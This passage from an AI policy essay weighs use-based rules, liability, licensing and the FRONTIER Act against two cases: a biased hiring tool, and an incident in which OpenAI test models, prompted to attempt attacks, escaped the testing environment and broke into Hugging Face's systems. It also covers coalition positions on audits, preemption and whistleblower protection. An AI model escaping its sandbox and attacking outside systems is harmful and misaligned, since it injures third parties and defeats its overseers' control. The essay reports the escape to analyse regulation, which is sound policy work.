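Use-based rules handle the hiring tool well, but how much harm they prevent depends on when the tool is checked. If the software wrongly rejects 50 qualified disabled people a month, a yearly audit might not find the problem until it had rejected 600. A good test before purchase could catch it before anyone was rejected, while lawsuits might take longer than an audit. A frontier licence would help only if the agency tested the underlying model for this bias, and even then the employer could introduce new bias by adding its own data.

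The same rules work much less well for the break-in, because it involved no customer, job applicant or public agency whose use of the model the rules could regulate. Hugging Face could have sued for its losses, but only afterwards. Criminal law might not help either, since American computer-crime law generally requires a person to have gained access intentionally.

The FRONTIER Act would come closer by requiring the largest developers to have a plan for how they use models internally and to let independent auditors check every year that they follow it, according to a summary from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026). The bill's text (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident that developers must report. The models' escape from OpenAI's testing environment would probably qualify, even though the company had prompted them to attempt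 attacks. A report can help other companies avoid the same mistake, but only after the first victim has been harmed.

Licensing might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI had not deployed the models, so a deployment licence would not yet have applied. An agency deciding whether to grant one would probably have demanded a test of their hacking ability, which is the activity that went wrong. Only a development licence could have helped, and only if it required OpenAI to isolate the test from other companies' systems. A law could impose that requirement without making anyone apply for a licence.

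EFF's proposals for better security would also address this case before any harm occurs. Guariglia asked the government to disclose the software flaws it finds instead of saving them for spying, and to install fixes faster on its own systems. Guariglia also wanted more investment in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, which account for at least 65% of software vulnerabilities. These measures would protect systems from both human hackers and AI, but they would take years, and a developer may run its next test as soon as next week.

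Two months before the attack, the research institute Data & Society published *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026). It called government oversight of AI models long overdue, but said it had to cover the whole chain of development and use, not only laboratory tests of frontier models.

### Harms that nobody can compensate

Supporters of licensing have a strong objection to relying on liability instead. A court can award money to an applicant who was unfairly rejected, but it can't compensate people who died in a pandemic, and the company responsible may be unable to pay their families.

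Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $500 million. A developer that cared only about money would spend up to $500 million to remove the danger, while society would gain from spending up to $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover the whole amount.

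EPIC and its partners largely accept this reasoning. They criticise rules that put the burden "onto those who have already suffered harm". EPIC's Ben Winters, who helped write the framework, said companies should have to prove that their products are safe. Bans on police face searches are also preventive, partly because nobody can give Robert Williams back the thirty hours he spent in custody. So both sides of the disagreement include people who want to prevent harm before it happens.

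The reply is a good argument for requiring safeguards before release, but they needn't include a licence. A law could require tests, an independent audit and strict security while letting the developer release the model without an official's approval. Licensing is justified only if these duties would leave too much danger and officials can tell which models to stop. The worse the possible harm, the less confident officials need to be before stopping a release, but this lower standard also makes it easier for them to use safety as a pretext.

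### What both sides have supported together

On 9 September 2026, CDT, Fight for the Future and Public Knowledge joined two AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI, in a letter to Trump published by ARI (2026). They asked the government to publish its secret framework for reviewing frontier models, except for details that had to stay confidential. They warned that secrecy put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. EFF had made a similar argument about vague rules. They did not ask the government to stop reviewing models. The ACLU, EFF and EPIC did not sign the letter.

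Incident reporting and audits have also attracted support from both sides. Public Knowledge opposed an early draft of the FRONTIER Act but endorsed the bill after its sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, according to Capitol Releases. In statements collected in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Now also welcomed the revised bill, though neither considered it perfect. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, a change that a privacy group defending state laws could easily support.

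Some of these organisations have found common ground in opposing preemption. Encode helped lead 77 groups against the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 (Common Sense Media, 2025), and the ACLU opposed it in its own letter. The moratorium would have blocked state rules on both catastrophic risk and hiring, so they had different laws to protect.

Whistleblower protection looks like an even easier compromise. It would bar companies from punishing employees who report dangers, including dangers in unreleased models. It would cost small developers little and give officials no power to block a release. The early draft of the FRONTIER Act included it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But none of the six groups in the table appears to have campaigned for it jointly with AI safety advocates, so for now it is only a plausible compromise.
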